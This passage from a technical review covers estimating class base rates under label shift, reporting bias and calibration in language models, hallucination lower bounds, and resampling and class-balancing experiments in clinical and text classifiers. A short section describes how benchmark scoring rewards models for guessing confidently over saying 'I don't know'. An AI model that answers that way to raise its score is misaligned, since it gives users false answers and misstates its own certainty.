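A 90% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in 90% of repeated samples. The width of the interval for the adjusted count depends heavily on the difference between sensitivity and false positive rate, because the formula divides by it. With 500 new cases and the usual detector, the difference is 0.80 and the interval around an estimate of 5% runs from about 2% to 8%. A weak detector with 60% sensitivity and a 40% false positive rate has a difference of only 0.20, so the interval extends about 18 points in each direction and the data are compatible with any base rate from zero to more than 20%.

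In *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, Tasche (2019) measured this effect in simulations with a strong classifier (AUC 0.96) and a weak one (AUC 0.76). With 500 new cases, a true base rate of 20% and exactly known error rates, the average 90% interval from the adjusted count was 8.5 percentage points wide for the strong classifier and 19 for the weak one. Maximum likelihood, which expectation-maximisation implements, reduced these widths to 7.4 and 15 points. The results bear on Forman's earlier, disputed argument that good estimation methods can work with much less accurate classifiers.

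The adjusted count is even less reliable when the class is rare. With 50 new cases, a true rate of 5% and the weak classifier, its interval was 38 percentage points wide and 38% of its estimates were exactly zero or one, so it is of little use for making corrections.

Larger samples of new cases help only up to a point, because the error rates are also estimates. Suppose 1% of cases are true, and developers believe that the false positive rate is 10% when it is really 11%. The detector flags 11.8% of cases, and the adjusted count gives a base rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate. An error of one point is common even when developers have measured the false positive rate on 1,000 labelled negatives, and they can't detect it by collecting more unlabelled cases.

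Intervals that ignore this source of error are too narrow. In one of Tasche's simulations, the error rates came from 100 labelled cases, and 90% intervals from a standard formula contained the true base rate only 69% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement, contained it 95% of the time but were nearly twice as wide, at 15 percentage points instead of 8.

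In *Inference with generalizable classifier predictions*, Evans, Weinberg and colleagues (2021) give a version of the procedure for scientists who use classifiers in place of human labels. Each round resamples the labelled training data, retrains the classifier, resamples the new data and estimates the base rate again. The spread of the estimates over many rounds gives the interval. Their example comes from cell biology, where a microscope video of one cell shows 5,000 to 10,000 bright spots, of which only about 5% are the event of interest.

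Evans and colleagues warn that the stated reliability of 90% or 95% applies across pairs of training and deployment data, not across the deployments of any particular classifier. A hospital with an unlucky training sample could get a misleading interval every month.

### Base rates that keep moving

The methods so far assume that all new cases share one base rate. When the rate keeps changing, as with influenza over a winter, old cases gradually become misleading, but an estimate from only the latest cases is noisy.

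A program can update the adjusted count after each new case by moving its estimate of the flag rate a small step towards the latest result and then applying the usual formula. A larger step tracks changes in the base rate faster but makes the estimates noisier. If the base rate jumps from 5% to 20%, the base-rate estimate reaches about 14% after 100 cases with a step of 1%, but only about 6% with a step of 0.1%. When the base rate is stable, the estimates have a standard deviation of about 3 points with the larger step and 1 point with the smaller one.

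Hu and Barria (2025), in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, similarly adapt expectation-maximisation to a stream. Their algorithm updates its estimate with each new case instead of averaging over the whole batch in every round, so the work per case does not grow with the length of the stream. It also uses a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible different sets of class frequencies are, and adjusts it as data arrive. They find the same conflict between speed and precision. According to Hu and Barria, the first online method for label shift appeared in 2021 and used gradient descent, which changes an estimate in small steps that reduce its error. Later methods had stronger mathematical guarantees, but theirs is the first Bayesian method.

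*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes a method that needs the whole batch at the start, although "incremental" suggests a stream. The method accepts the most confident predictions as they are and counts their classes. It then takes the remaining cases in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction using the current count, and adds the resulting label to the count. A final pass corrects the whole batch. The method uses only the most likely class, so it needs less complete calibration than expectation-maximisation, but it assumes that confident predictions are nearly always right. In the example with 100 cases, where about two-thirds of the confident positives are wrong, it would return 14%, the same as the plain count.

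### When more than the class frequencies has changed

With all these estimators, any change in the scores counts as a change in the base rate. If a new scanner raised the detector's false positive rate from 10% to 14%, the adjusted count would give a base rate of 5% for a population with no true cases.

Expectation-maximisation can fail even more badly. At the diabetes clinic in the earlier example, the model correctly gives every patient a risk of 20%, but the training base rate was 6.5%, so the method treats each score as evidence for an event. Its first estimate of the clinic's base rate is 20%, and later estimates rise to 47%, 76% and 92%, approaching 100%.

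González and colleagues tested this kind of failure with classifiers that labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In one experiment, the classifiers were trained on reviews of electronics and tested only on reviews of books, with half the reviews positive in both sets. Expectation-maximisation still misestimated the base rate by an average of 20 points, and the plain average of the predicted probabilities was off by 6.5 points. When the product mix stayed the same, the errors were 1.5 and 0.9 points respectively.

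The plain average is not safer in general. When the share of positive reviews also rose to 75% and the product mix changed by half as much, its error was 11.3 points, against 3.1 for expectation-maximisation. In another experiment, González and colleagues changed the base rate by adding or removing positive reviews of only one type of product. The adjusted methods were less accurate than under pure label shift, while plain counting was more accurate because two of its errors partly cancelled. They conclude that there is no general way to reliably identify which kind of shift a system faces.

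Some checks can at least rule out label shift. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, uses the fact that label shift leaves the AUC unchanged. One can calculate an implied AUC without labels by treating the corrected probabilities as true, so that a case with a probability of 0.3 counts as 30% of a positive and 70% of a negative. If the implied AUC differs from the AUC in the training population by more than chance would explain, something besides the class frequencies has changed. The check would reject label shift at the diabetes clinic, where the implied AUC is 0.50. A matching AUC is weaker evidence, since other changes can also leave the AUC the same.

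Even a reliable outside figure for the new base rate, such as one from a disease registry, is not enough to determine each patient's probability. Tasche points out that many adjustments make the average prediction match a given rate. For example, one could multiply every probability by the same number, capping the results at 1, or multiply all the odds by the same number. The two methods assign different risks to the same people, and which one to use depends on what one assumes has changed.

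## Why a language model's expectations follow its training text

The developers of a pneumonia detector can count how many of their training X-rays are labeled as showing pneumonia. A language model's training text has no such labels, but the model still learns how common things are. It produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, it works through an enormous collection of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

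Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "cold" 70% of the time and "flu" 30% of the time. If a model gives "cold" a probability of q and "flu" the rest, its average loss is

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The loss is 0.69 if q is 0.5, 0.61 if q is 0.7 and 0.76 if q is 0.9. It is lowest when q is exactly 0.7, the frequency in the text. If the model were completely certain (q = 1), the loss would be infinite, because the model would assign "flu" a probability of zero.

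Real models only approximate this minimum, because most long phrases occur once or never and the model has to generalise from similar ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining should still produce a weak form of calibration. A large model can easily learn to multiply all its higher probabilities by a common factor, so if that change would reduce the loss, training has not finished. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining.

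The frequency a model learns for a word depends on the words before it. "Cold" may have a probability of 70% after one phrase and 20% after another, so the model has no single base rate for colds, and rewording a question can change the rate it uses.

### What people mention and what happens

A model that matched its training text perfectly would still have learned only how often people mention things. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) compares that frequency with how often things actually happen, using about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. In that text, "murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times, and "was late" occurred about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Official US figures for 2006 allow a direct comparison between mentions of crashes and actual crashes.

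| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions of a crash or accident | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text covers more than one country and year, so the last column is only a rough guide, but motorcycles and aeroplanes differ by a factor of about 2,700.

Writers leave out the obvious and, as Gordon and Van Durme note, favour what interests people, however rare it is. The distortion varies by genre, so a developer who adds more newspapers or fiction to the training text also changes the frequencies that the model learns.

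Ordinary facts do leave indirect traces in text. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. This may help explain why models can do better than simple counts. Shwartz and Choi, in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that early language models estimated the likelihood of common but unspoken events better than their training text would suggest, though they overestimated the likelihood of very rare ones.

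Colours are a similar case. "Green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in Google's digitised books. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, report that RoBERTa, a small language model, ranked green first as the colour of most bananas. For objects with one typical colour, counts of word pairs gave the right colour 44% of the time, while the largest version of GPT-3 reached 82% after seeing five examples. GPT-3's higher score is compatible with how models train, because the loss depends on whole passages and not just on neighbouring words. Liu and colleagues suggest that unusual colours may seldom appear in sentences with words such as "most", which their prompt included.

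Other omissions from the training data are harder to make up for. Kamath and colleagues point out that black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, so a model trained on captioned images can combine what it has learned about the color with what it has learned about the object. But scenes described as "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, and captions rarely contain such phrases. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), models correctly give impossible events low probabilities because text hardly ever describes them. Models have more difficulty separating likely events from unlikely ones, since people discuss unusual events at length.

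### Always giving the likeliest answer

The way a program chooses words from the model's probabilities can exaggerate a learned frequency. Suppose the model gives "cold" a probability of 70%. A program that samples, or draws words at random according to their probabilities, will answer "cold" about 70% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely word will answer "cold" every time.

The better method depends on the request. Someone who wants to know the typical illness should get "cold" every time, and sampling would give the wrong answer in 30% of cases. Always picking the likeliest answer is also best for guessing individual cases. If 70% of patients have colds, it is right 70% of the time, compared with 58% for sampling (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). But with this method, a researcher who asks for the illnesses of 1,000 imaginary patients, one at a time, would get 1,000 colds. The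 plain count described earlier fails in a similar way because it turns every probability into a yes or a no before adding them up.

Many programs use a temperature setting between the two, which raises each probability to a power before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, so the share of colds rises from 70% to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%.

None of these settings corrects for the difference between text and the world. If only 40% of real patients had colds and more had flu, the model would still answer "cold" 70% of the time when sampling, and every time when picking the most likely answer.

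### A floor under the errors of a pretrained model

Reporting bias makes a model wrong about how common things are. A model can also be wrong about individual facts, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on such errors, usually called hallucinations, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Each question has a fixed set of possible answers. One of them is correct, and all were equally likely to be, independently of the answers to other questions.
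- The training data are N independent examples, each with a question and a response, and the model later meets questions from the same source.
- Every response in the data is either the correct answer or "I don't know".
- There is only one way to write each answer.

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N. Under these assumptions, any learning method produces a model for which, with a probability of at least 99%,

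error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces responses to which it gives a probability above 1/E and how often those same responses occur in the source of the training text.

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of birthdays. Of these, 800 are about 40 famous people and 200 are about people who appear once each, so the singleton rate is 20%. The model can memorise all 240 birthdays, including those that appear only once, so its errors come from questions about people who are not in the data. The singleton rate estimates how often such people will come up, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The next question therefore has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. Any date the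 model gives for that person has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that always names a date will get nearly 20% of all questions wrong.

With only 1,000 examples, the third term is greater than 1, so the theorem guarantees no minimum error rate. With 100 million examples and the same singleton rate, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5, so a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate would be no more than about 20.1%, so the 18.0% minimum is close to the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

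The proof uses the model to classify statements as true or false, in a mixture with equal parts of each. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. For people who never appeared in training, the model's probabilities cannot depend on the true birthday, so the classifier is wrong at least half the time on average. Its overall error rate is therefore at least half the share of unseen people. The model's error rate is at least twice the classifier's, so it is at least the full share of unseen people, apart from the small corrections in the formula.

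A model can avoid this minimum error rate by giving up calibration. If it gave the right date for everyone it had seen and "I don't know" for everyone else, it would make no errors. But if the training text always gives a date, δ for this model is about 20%, which cancels the singleton rate. The theorem therefore applies to models that give answers as often as their training text does, which the usual pretraining loss encourages.

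Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives an earlier version of the result, which does not include questions or the option of "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) separates two consequences of that version: a calibrated model must make some false statements if the unseen share is large enough, and the rate of false statements is close to that share. It also notes that the earlier guarantee disappears for a very large collection of text without an added assumption about the probabilities of individual facts.

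The floor explains only some errors. Almost every text collection mentions national capitals many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the formula sets no useful limit. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Invented references to books and articles are harder to explain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that models have often invented such references even though most publications probably appear in the text several times. They suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles.

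### Common associations that override the prompt

Models also make mistakes about facts they have learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that some of these errors occur because a common association outweighs the one the prompt calls for. In one example, a person asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Text often links short distances with walking, and that link can override the purpose of the trip.

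In their mathematical model, a prompt activates a "key", such as the distance or the car wash, and the key activates a "task", such as choosing the quickest way to travel. Each pair of key and task has a prior probability equal to its frequency in the training text. For a prompt with one correct pair and one more common shortcut pair, the theorem states approximately that

P(shortcut answer) ÷ P(correct answer) ≥ frequency of shortcut pair ÷ frequency of correct pair

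If the shortcut pair is thirty times as common as the correct pair, the wrong answer is at least thirty times as likely as the right one. The theorem assumes that no other pairs matter, that each pair leads almost entirely to its own answer, and that the shortcut pair predicts its answer at least as strongly as the correct pair predicts its own.

The strongest assumption is that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative probabilities of the two pairs. In Bayes' theorem, this means the likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Kahneman and Tversky observed the opposite mistake, in which people ignore the base rate instead of the evidence. Making this assumption also means assuming much of the conclusion. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail if the training text often contained both keys together, because the model may then have learned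 which key matters.

In a more general version of their argument, the prompt also affects the answer, but only up to a limit. If the prompt favours the correct pair by 20 to 1 and the shortcut is thirty times as common, the odds still favour the wrong answer by 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. If the prompt favours the correct pair by 100 to 1, the probability of the wrong answer falls to 23%. Frequency therefore matters most when the model makes little use of the prompt.

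Nobody has yet shown that this happens inside the models. Hu and colleagues did not measure the relevant frequencies in any training text. In their tests with pairs of similar scientists, models erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They conclude that the errors come from particular associations, such as one between a scientist and an award, rather than from fame in general.

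### What training after pretraining changes

Before releasing a model, developers train it further, often by rewarding some responses over others. This training is not meant only to match the frequencies in text, so the calibration argument and the lower bound on errors may not apply to the released model. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for pretrained models that remain calibrated.

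Later training can also encourage guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it always guesses. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini left more unanswered and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

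Models also differ in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it did not answer correctly. In September 2026 the three lowest rates listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* were 1%, 12% and 13%. The figures do not isolate the effect of later training, because the models also differ in their pretraining text, but they do show that a deployed model can guess less readily than people do in writing.

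A low rate does not indicate wide knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the 1% rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest factual accuracy on the test, 67%, but was not among the three models with the lowest rates. The rate also does not account for how many questions a model gets right. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest gives wrong answers to 20% of all questions.

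A model can avoid errors about birthdays that weren't in its training data by declining to answer, but this may do little about reporting bias. People write a lot about plane crashes, so a model can confidently misjudge how common they are.

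## Experiments that change only the class frequencies

Bayes' theorem gives the right adjustment for a new base rate, and researchers can measure by experiment how much harm a real model does without it. They take a trained model and a labelled test set, resample the test set so that the classes appear in new proportions, and compare the model's results before and after. The model and the kinds of cases within each class stay the same.

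Suppose a test set contains 500 X-rays with pneumonia and 500 without. A researcher who keeps all the negative X-rays and a random 50 of the positive ones will have ten negatives for every positive. The organisers of the Barrett's oesophagus competition similarly resampled their images to one positive for every hundred negatives.

Apart from chance, any difference in the results of these experiments must come from the class frequencies. Comparing two hospitals could not isolate this effect, because hospitals also differ in their scanners, patients and record-keeping. However, real deployments involve those other differences, which the experiments leave out. Resampling also makes the label shift assumption true by construction, so correction methods face exactly the problem they were designed for. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026)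 describes its own experiments of this kind as an optimistic case for such corrections.

Resampling can distort the measurements too. Drawing each case at most once shrinks the test set, sometimes severely, while allowing repeats introduces duplicates. Iqbal and colleagues found that allowing repeats raised their measure of calibration error by 0.05 to 1.4 percentage points even when the class frequencies stayed the same. They therefore compared the calibration error on each shifted test set with the error on a control set resampled the same way at the original frequencies.

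### Thirty medical image tasks

Godau and colleagues applied the design to 30 medical image classification tasks. They varied the imbalance ratio (the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest) from 1 to 10. They measured how far the model's probabilities, decision threshold and validation results were from the right values for the new population.

The table shows why all three go wrong together. It uses the detector from the earlier examples, which was trained on balanced data and has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate. The F1 score, a common summary of a detector's performance, is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value.

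| Non-cases per case | Base rate | True probability for a score of 0.90 | Best threshold if both errors cost the same | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.62 |

In the bottom row, a score of 0.90 no longer justifies a flag. Among 110 cases, the detector misses one of the 10 true cases and raises 10 false alarms, for a total of 11 errors, while a program that never flagged anything would make only 10. The developer's F1 score of 0.90 was accurate for the balanced test set, but a hospital that relied on it would get far worse results than it expected. Accuracy would not reveal the problem, since it is 90% in every row.

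Godau and colleagues found the same three problems in their trained networks, and these grew with the mismatch. They propose a five-step workflow that needs no labelled images from the new site. Developers estimate the new class frequencies, recalibrate the model with them, choose a performance measure that takes them into account, set the decision rule to match, and then validate the result on outside data.

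One suitable measure is expected cost, the average cost of the errors per case. With A for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a missed case, it is

expected cost = base rate × share of cases missed × M + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × A

Developers can measure the false positive and false negative rates on their old test set and combine them with the new base rate to estimate performance in deployment, which they cannot do from an F1 score alone.

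The workflow depends on a good estimate of the new class frequencies. A later extension of the work, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), concludes that such estimates can be accurate and reliable without labels from the new site, and that the workflow could lead to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice. These results are encouraging for label shift, but the estimators described earlier can fail badly when the images also change.

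### Models that choose among a caller's options

Iqbal and colleagues studied typed decision models, a recent kind of AI system. The caller supplies an input and a list of options, such as "complaint", "payment" and "lost card", and the model returns a probability for each option rather than writing text. They focused on Jev, a commercial model released in September 2026, which its vendor describes as calibrated. They compared it with DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model they had trained further on labelled examples of each task.

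Iqbal and colleagues used five public datasets. Two contain requests to digital assistants, and the other three contain financial news, possible hate speech, and questions to sort by type. They shifted the class frequencies by drawing new ones at random from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the training frequencies. A parameter, α, sets the strength of the shift, and the main tests used a "moderate" setting of α = 1, which can still produce a large change. With three classes that are equally common in the training data, this setting makes every possible split equally likely, so one class accounts for more than half the cases in three draws out of four.

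They measured two kinds of damage. Expected calibration error compares a model's confidence in its chosen answer with how often that answer is right. The calculation sorts answers into 15 bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. On the hate speech data, for example, Jev was at least 90% confident in 45.5% of its answers, but only 67.4% of those were correct.

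The other measure is how much the error rate rises after the shift among the cases a model handles by itself. A bank, for example, might let a model route customers' messages when its confidence is above a threshold, and send the rest to an employee. Iqbal and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it would handle 80% of the cases in a development set.

The table gives the calibration results in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that was statistically significant after adjustment for the study's 35 tests.

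| Dataset | Jev's error without shift | Extra increase for Jev over DeBERTa, 50 shifts | The same, 2,000 shifts | Effect of label-free correction on Jev, 50 shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests, 150 classes | 0.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Home assistant requests, 64 classes | 3.6 | +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Financial news, 3 classes | 9.5 | +1.7* | +0.4 | −2.7* |
| Hate speech, 3 classes | 27.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.8* |
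| Question types, 6 classes | 4.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.1 |

On financial news, the error rate above the threshold also rose 2.5 points more for Jev than for DeBERTa. No other dataset showed a significant difference on either measure.

Even the result for financial news is doubtful. The difference between the two models varied so much from one shift to the next (a standard deviation of 5.4 points) that an average over 50 shifts can easily be off by a point. With five other sets of 50 shifts, the average difference ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 points. The researchers had also used the financial news test set to check their code before they finalized their analysis plan. They conclude that the study does not show Jev to be more fragile than a trained classifier.

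Stronger shifts increased calibration error more. At α = 0.1, Jev's error rose by 2.5 points on hate speech and 2.4 on question types, compared with 0.7 and 0.4 for DeBERTa. A simple word-count classifier trained on the same hate speech data had a larger increase than Jev, 3.3 points, so training on the task does not necessarily protect a model.

The worst shifts were also much worse than the average. On financial news, the error rate above Jev's threshold rose by an average of only 0.4 points across 200 moderate shifts, but by about 10 points or more in one shift in twenty. On hate speech, the largest rise was 22 points.

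### How much the correction recovered

Iqbal and colleagues used expectation-maximisation to correct Jev without labels, starting from Jev's implicit prior, which they estimated from its average predictions on the development set. This helped most on the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. The effect was more stable than the difference between the models. It kept the same sign in five other sets of shifts and stayed between 1.7 and 2.7 points on financial news.

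The improvement was still small compared with the remaining error. The next table shows Jev's calibration error in percentage points, averaged over 200 moderate shifts. "Labelled recalibration" means adjusting the model on labelled development data from before the shift, then applying expectation-maximisation.

| Method | Financial news | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10.7 | 27.1 |
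| Label-free correction | 8.9 | 25.4 |
| Correction with the exact new class frequencies | 6.3 | 18.3 |
| Labelled recalibration | 3.8 | 7.1 |

Correcting for the exact new class frequencies would still have left an error of 18.3 points on hate speech, because most of Jev's error on that task does not come from the shift. The model is also over-confident at the original frequencies, and measuring by how much requires labelled examples. Recalibrating with labelled examples helped even though they came from the old population.

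Using the recorded class frequencies in place of the implicit prior made calibration worse. On financial news, 59.5% of the development examples were neutral, but Jev's predictions gave that class an average probability of only 41.0%. When Iqbal and colleagues started the correction from the recorded frequencies, it adjusted for this bias as if it were a change in the population, and the calibration error rose from 10.7 to 17.2 points.

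A separate simulation with perfectly calibrated probabilities shows that the estimation step can work well. With 150 classes, about 35% of cases would have had to change class for the uncorrected frequencies to match the true new ones. Expectation-maximisation cut this to 6.8%, close to the 6.2% left by counting the true labels in the sample. When the probabilities were under-confident, expectation-maximisation left 9.3%. In the simulation, as in the main experiments, the correct answer was always among the options. If an earlier program has removed the correct option, its probability is zero, and no change of base rate can restore it.

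### Balancing the training data

Other experiments change the class frequencies in the training data and leave the test set unchanged. They reproduce what developers do when they balance their data, either by discarding negatives at random (undersampling) or by repeating positives (oversampling). SMOTE, a popular variant of oversampling, creates artificial positives by blending the features of similar real ones.

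van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three with logistic regression on simulated patients. They combined three event rates, two sizes of training set and four numbers of predictors into 24 scenarios, ran each 2,000 times, and tested the models on 100,000 new patients at the original event rate. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that one must add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. A negative value means that the model overestimates risk.

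| True event rate | Median intercept after balancing | Constant from the correction formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.7 or lower | −0.85 |
| 10% | −2.1 or lower | −2.20 |
| 1% | −4.5 or lower | −4.60 |

Without balancing, the median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03. The distortion from balancing is almost exactly what Bayes' theorem predicts for a model that has learned a base rate of 50%. With an intercept of −4.5, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of about 1%.

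Because the error is nearly constant, it is easy to correct in logistic regression. When van den Goorbergh and colleagues refitted only the intercept on the original training data, the median returned to between −0.07 and 0.03, except in a model with 24 predictors. Undersampling had left that model with only about 25 events and 25 non-events, too few to fit an ordinary logistic regression reliably. Oversampling and SMOTE also made predictions too extreme, which a new intercept does not correct.

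Balancing did not improve how well the models ranked patients. In every scenario, the models trained on the original data had a median AUC at least as high as that of the models trained on balanced data. Undersampling often lowered the AUC, especially with rare events, small samples and many predictors, because it discards most of the data.

The same researchers also built models to recognise malignant ovarian tumours in 3,369 women, about 20% of whom had one. All the models had an AUC of 0.79 to 0.80, but balancing greatly inflated the predicted probabilities. As a result, using the balanced models to refer patients for specialist surgery at a threshold of 30% or higher would have been worse than referring nobody, with unnecessary referrals weighted as the threshold implies.

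Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, extended the test to more flexible methods, including random forests, which average many decision trees. They combined six learning algorithms with four balancing methods and a control with no correction, and trained the resulting 30 models in 18 scenarios with event rates of 50%, 20% and 2%. In every scenario, the uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones.

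Carriero and colleagues fitted a new intercept to the outcomes of the same patients on whom they tested the model, but this did not always restore calibration. A likely reason is that these methods change more than the intercept. SMOTE creates positives that lie between real positive cases, so features within the positive class no longer vary as they do in real patients, and a flexible model can learn that artificial pattern. In *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues likewise found that training on balanced data led to very poor calibration, and that a correction using the known class frequencies generally did better.

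A study of real patient records gave the same result as the simulations. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models for ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, changing only the class frequencies in the training data. The outcomes ranged from diabetes to death in intensive care. Compared with training on the original data, oversampling lowered the AUC by 0.002, undersampling by 0.004 and SMOTE by 0.01. The change for undersampling was not statistically significant.

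They measured the accuracy of the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not). Balancing raised the score by 0.029 to 0.080. A model that predicted a 5% risk for everyone in a population where 5% have the event would score 0.0475, so an increase of this size can make a model's score worse than that of a model with no useful predictors.

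*Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a systematic review, describes a published model with this problem. Its developers gave each suicide in the training data 124 times the weight of each non-suicide. In a well-fitted model, such weights multiply the predicted odds by 124, so a person with a true risk of 0.8% would appear to have a 50% risk. The review reports that the effect is visible in the model's calibration curves.

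### When balancing can still be worthwhile

Poor calibration doesn't matter if nobody uses the probabilities. A team that can examine just the 100 most suspicious insurance claims each week needs only a good ranking. Undersampling can then save computing time, or the cost of collecting data, as in King and Zeng's study of wars. Some algorithms also learn poorly from rare cases. Elkan, for example, found decision trees that had been pruned to a single node.

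Balancing also changes decisions if the software has a fixed threshold. In the simulations with a 1% event rate, a logistic regression trained on unbalanced data had a median sensitivity of 0% at a threshold of 0.5, because it hardly ever estimated a risk that high. Balancing brought sensitivity and specificity closer together. If nobody can change the threshold in a device, balancing may be the only practical way to make the model detect any events.

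But most developers can change the threshold, and van den Goorbergh and colleagues got similar results by doing so. For the ovarian tumours, the models trained on the unbalanced data found about 30% of the malignant ones at a threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, gave sensitivity and specificity of roughly 70% to 78%, the same range as balancing. It also left the probabilities usable for other decisions.

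It is less clear whether balancing ever improves the ranking itself. Yang (2022) noted that there was no consensus on its value for clinical models and that several earlier studies had reported benefits. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* cites a project in which a combination of resampling methods improved the detection of rare deaths after surgery. It also cites a comparison in which resampling raised the apparent discrimination of some algorithms but often made them predict too many events. Better detection at one threshold is weak evidence of a better model, because inflating every probability would also improve detection. A higher AUC on new patients would be stronger evidence, but Andersen and colleagues found no sign of a general gain across their ten datasets. A developer with an unusual algorithm or dataset can test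 whether balancing improves AUC and then recalibrate the model.

### Why the estimates of harm differ so much

Balancing can turn a 1% risk into a 50% risk, but moderate shifts changed Jev's average calibration error by less than 1.5 points on every dataset, mainly because they are much smaller changes. Moving from a base rate of 50% to one of 1% divides the prior odds by 99. A shift from 60% to 80%, which would be ordinary in the study of Jev, multiplies them by less than 3. Balancing also pushes every rare-event model in the same direction, whereas the random shifts were centred on the training frequencies and often made a task easier. On hate speech, Jev's calibration error fell by an average of 1.0 point under moderate shift.

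The choice of measure also matters. If the balanced detector, which gives a score of either 0.90 or 0.10, is used where 1 case in 100 is positive, it flags 108 of 1,000 cases, of which 9 are true, and passes 892, of which 891 are harmless. It is 90% confident in every answer, and 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct. Its expected calibration error, as Iqbal and colleagues define it, is therefore zero, although only 8.3% of its flags are right. The measure groups all answers with the same confidence, so the over-confident flags and under-confident passes cancel out. A calibration intercept would reveal the problem because it uses the predicted probability of the rare event. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure calibration separately for each class. But they also reported the Brier score, which uses the probabilities of all the options and likewise changed little under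 moderate shift, so the choice of measure is only part of the explanation.

Models also differ in how much they rely on the base rate. Jev chose the right option for 97.8% of the requests in the 150-class dataset, so there were few doubtful cases for new class frequencies to affect. The patients simulated by van den Goorbergh and colleagues were much harder to tell apart, and even the model that generated the data had an AUC of only about 0.75. Jev was often wrong on hate speech, and its error without any shift was already so large that a few extra points made little difference to the total.

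An average over 2,000 shifts is useful for comparing two models, but a hospital or a bank faces its own particular shift. When a model trained on balanced data is used to detect a rare disease, the direction of the shift is known in advance, and its size is closer to that of the shifts in the balancing experiments.

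## Experiments that set learned expectations against the evidence in the input

Researchers can resample a test set of X-rays, but they cannot resample the world that a language model learned from. They can, however, choose tasks in which the input fully determines the answer, so how common the answer is in text should not matter. They then compare the model's accuracy on items with common answers to its accuracy on matching items with rare ones.

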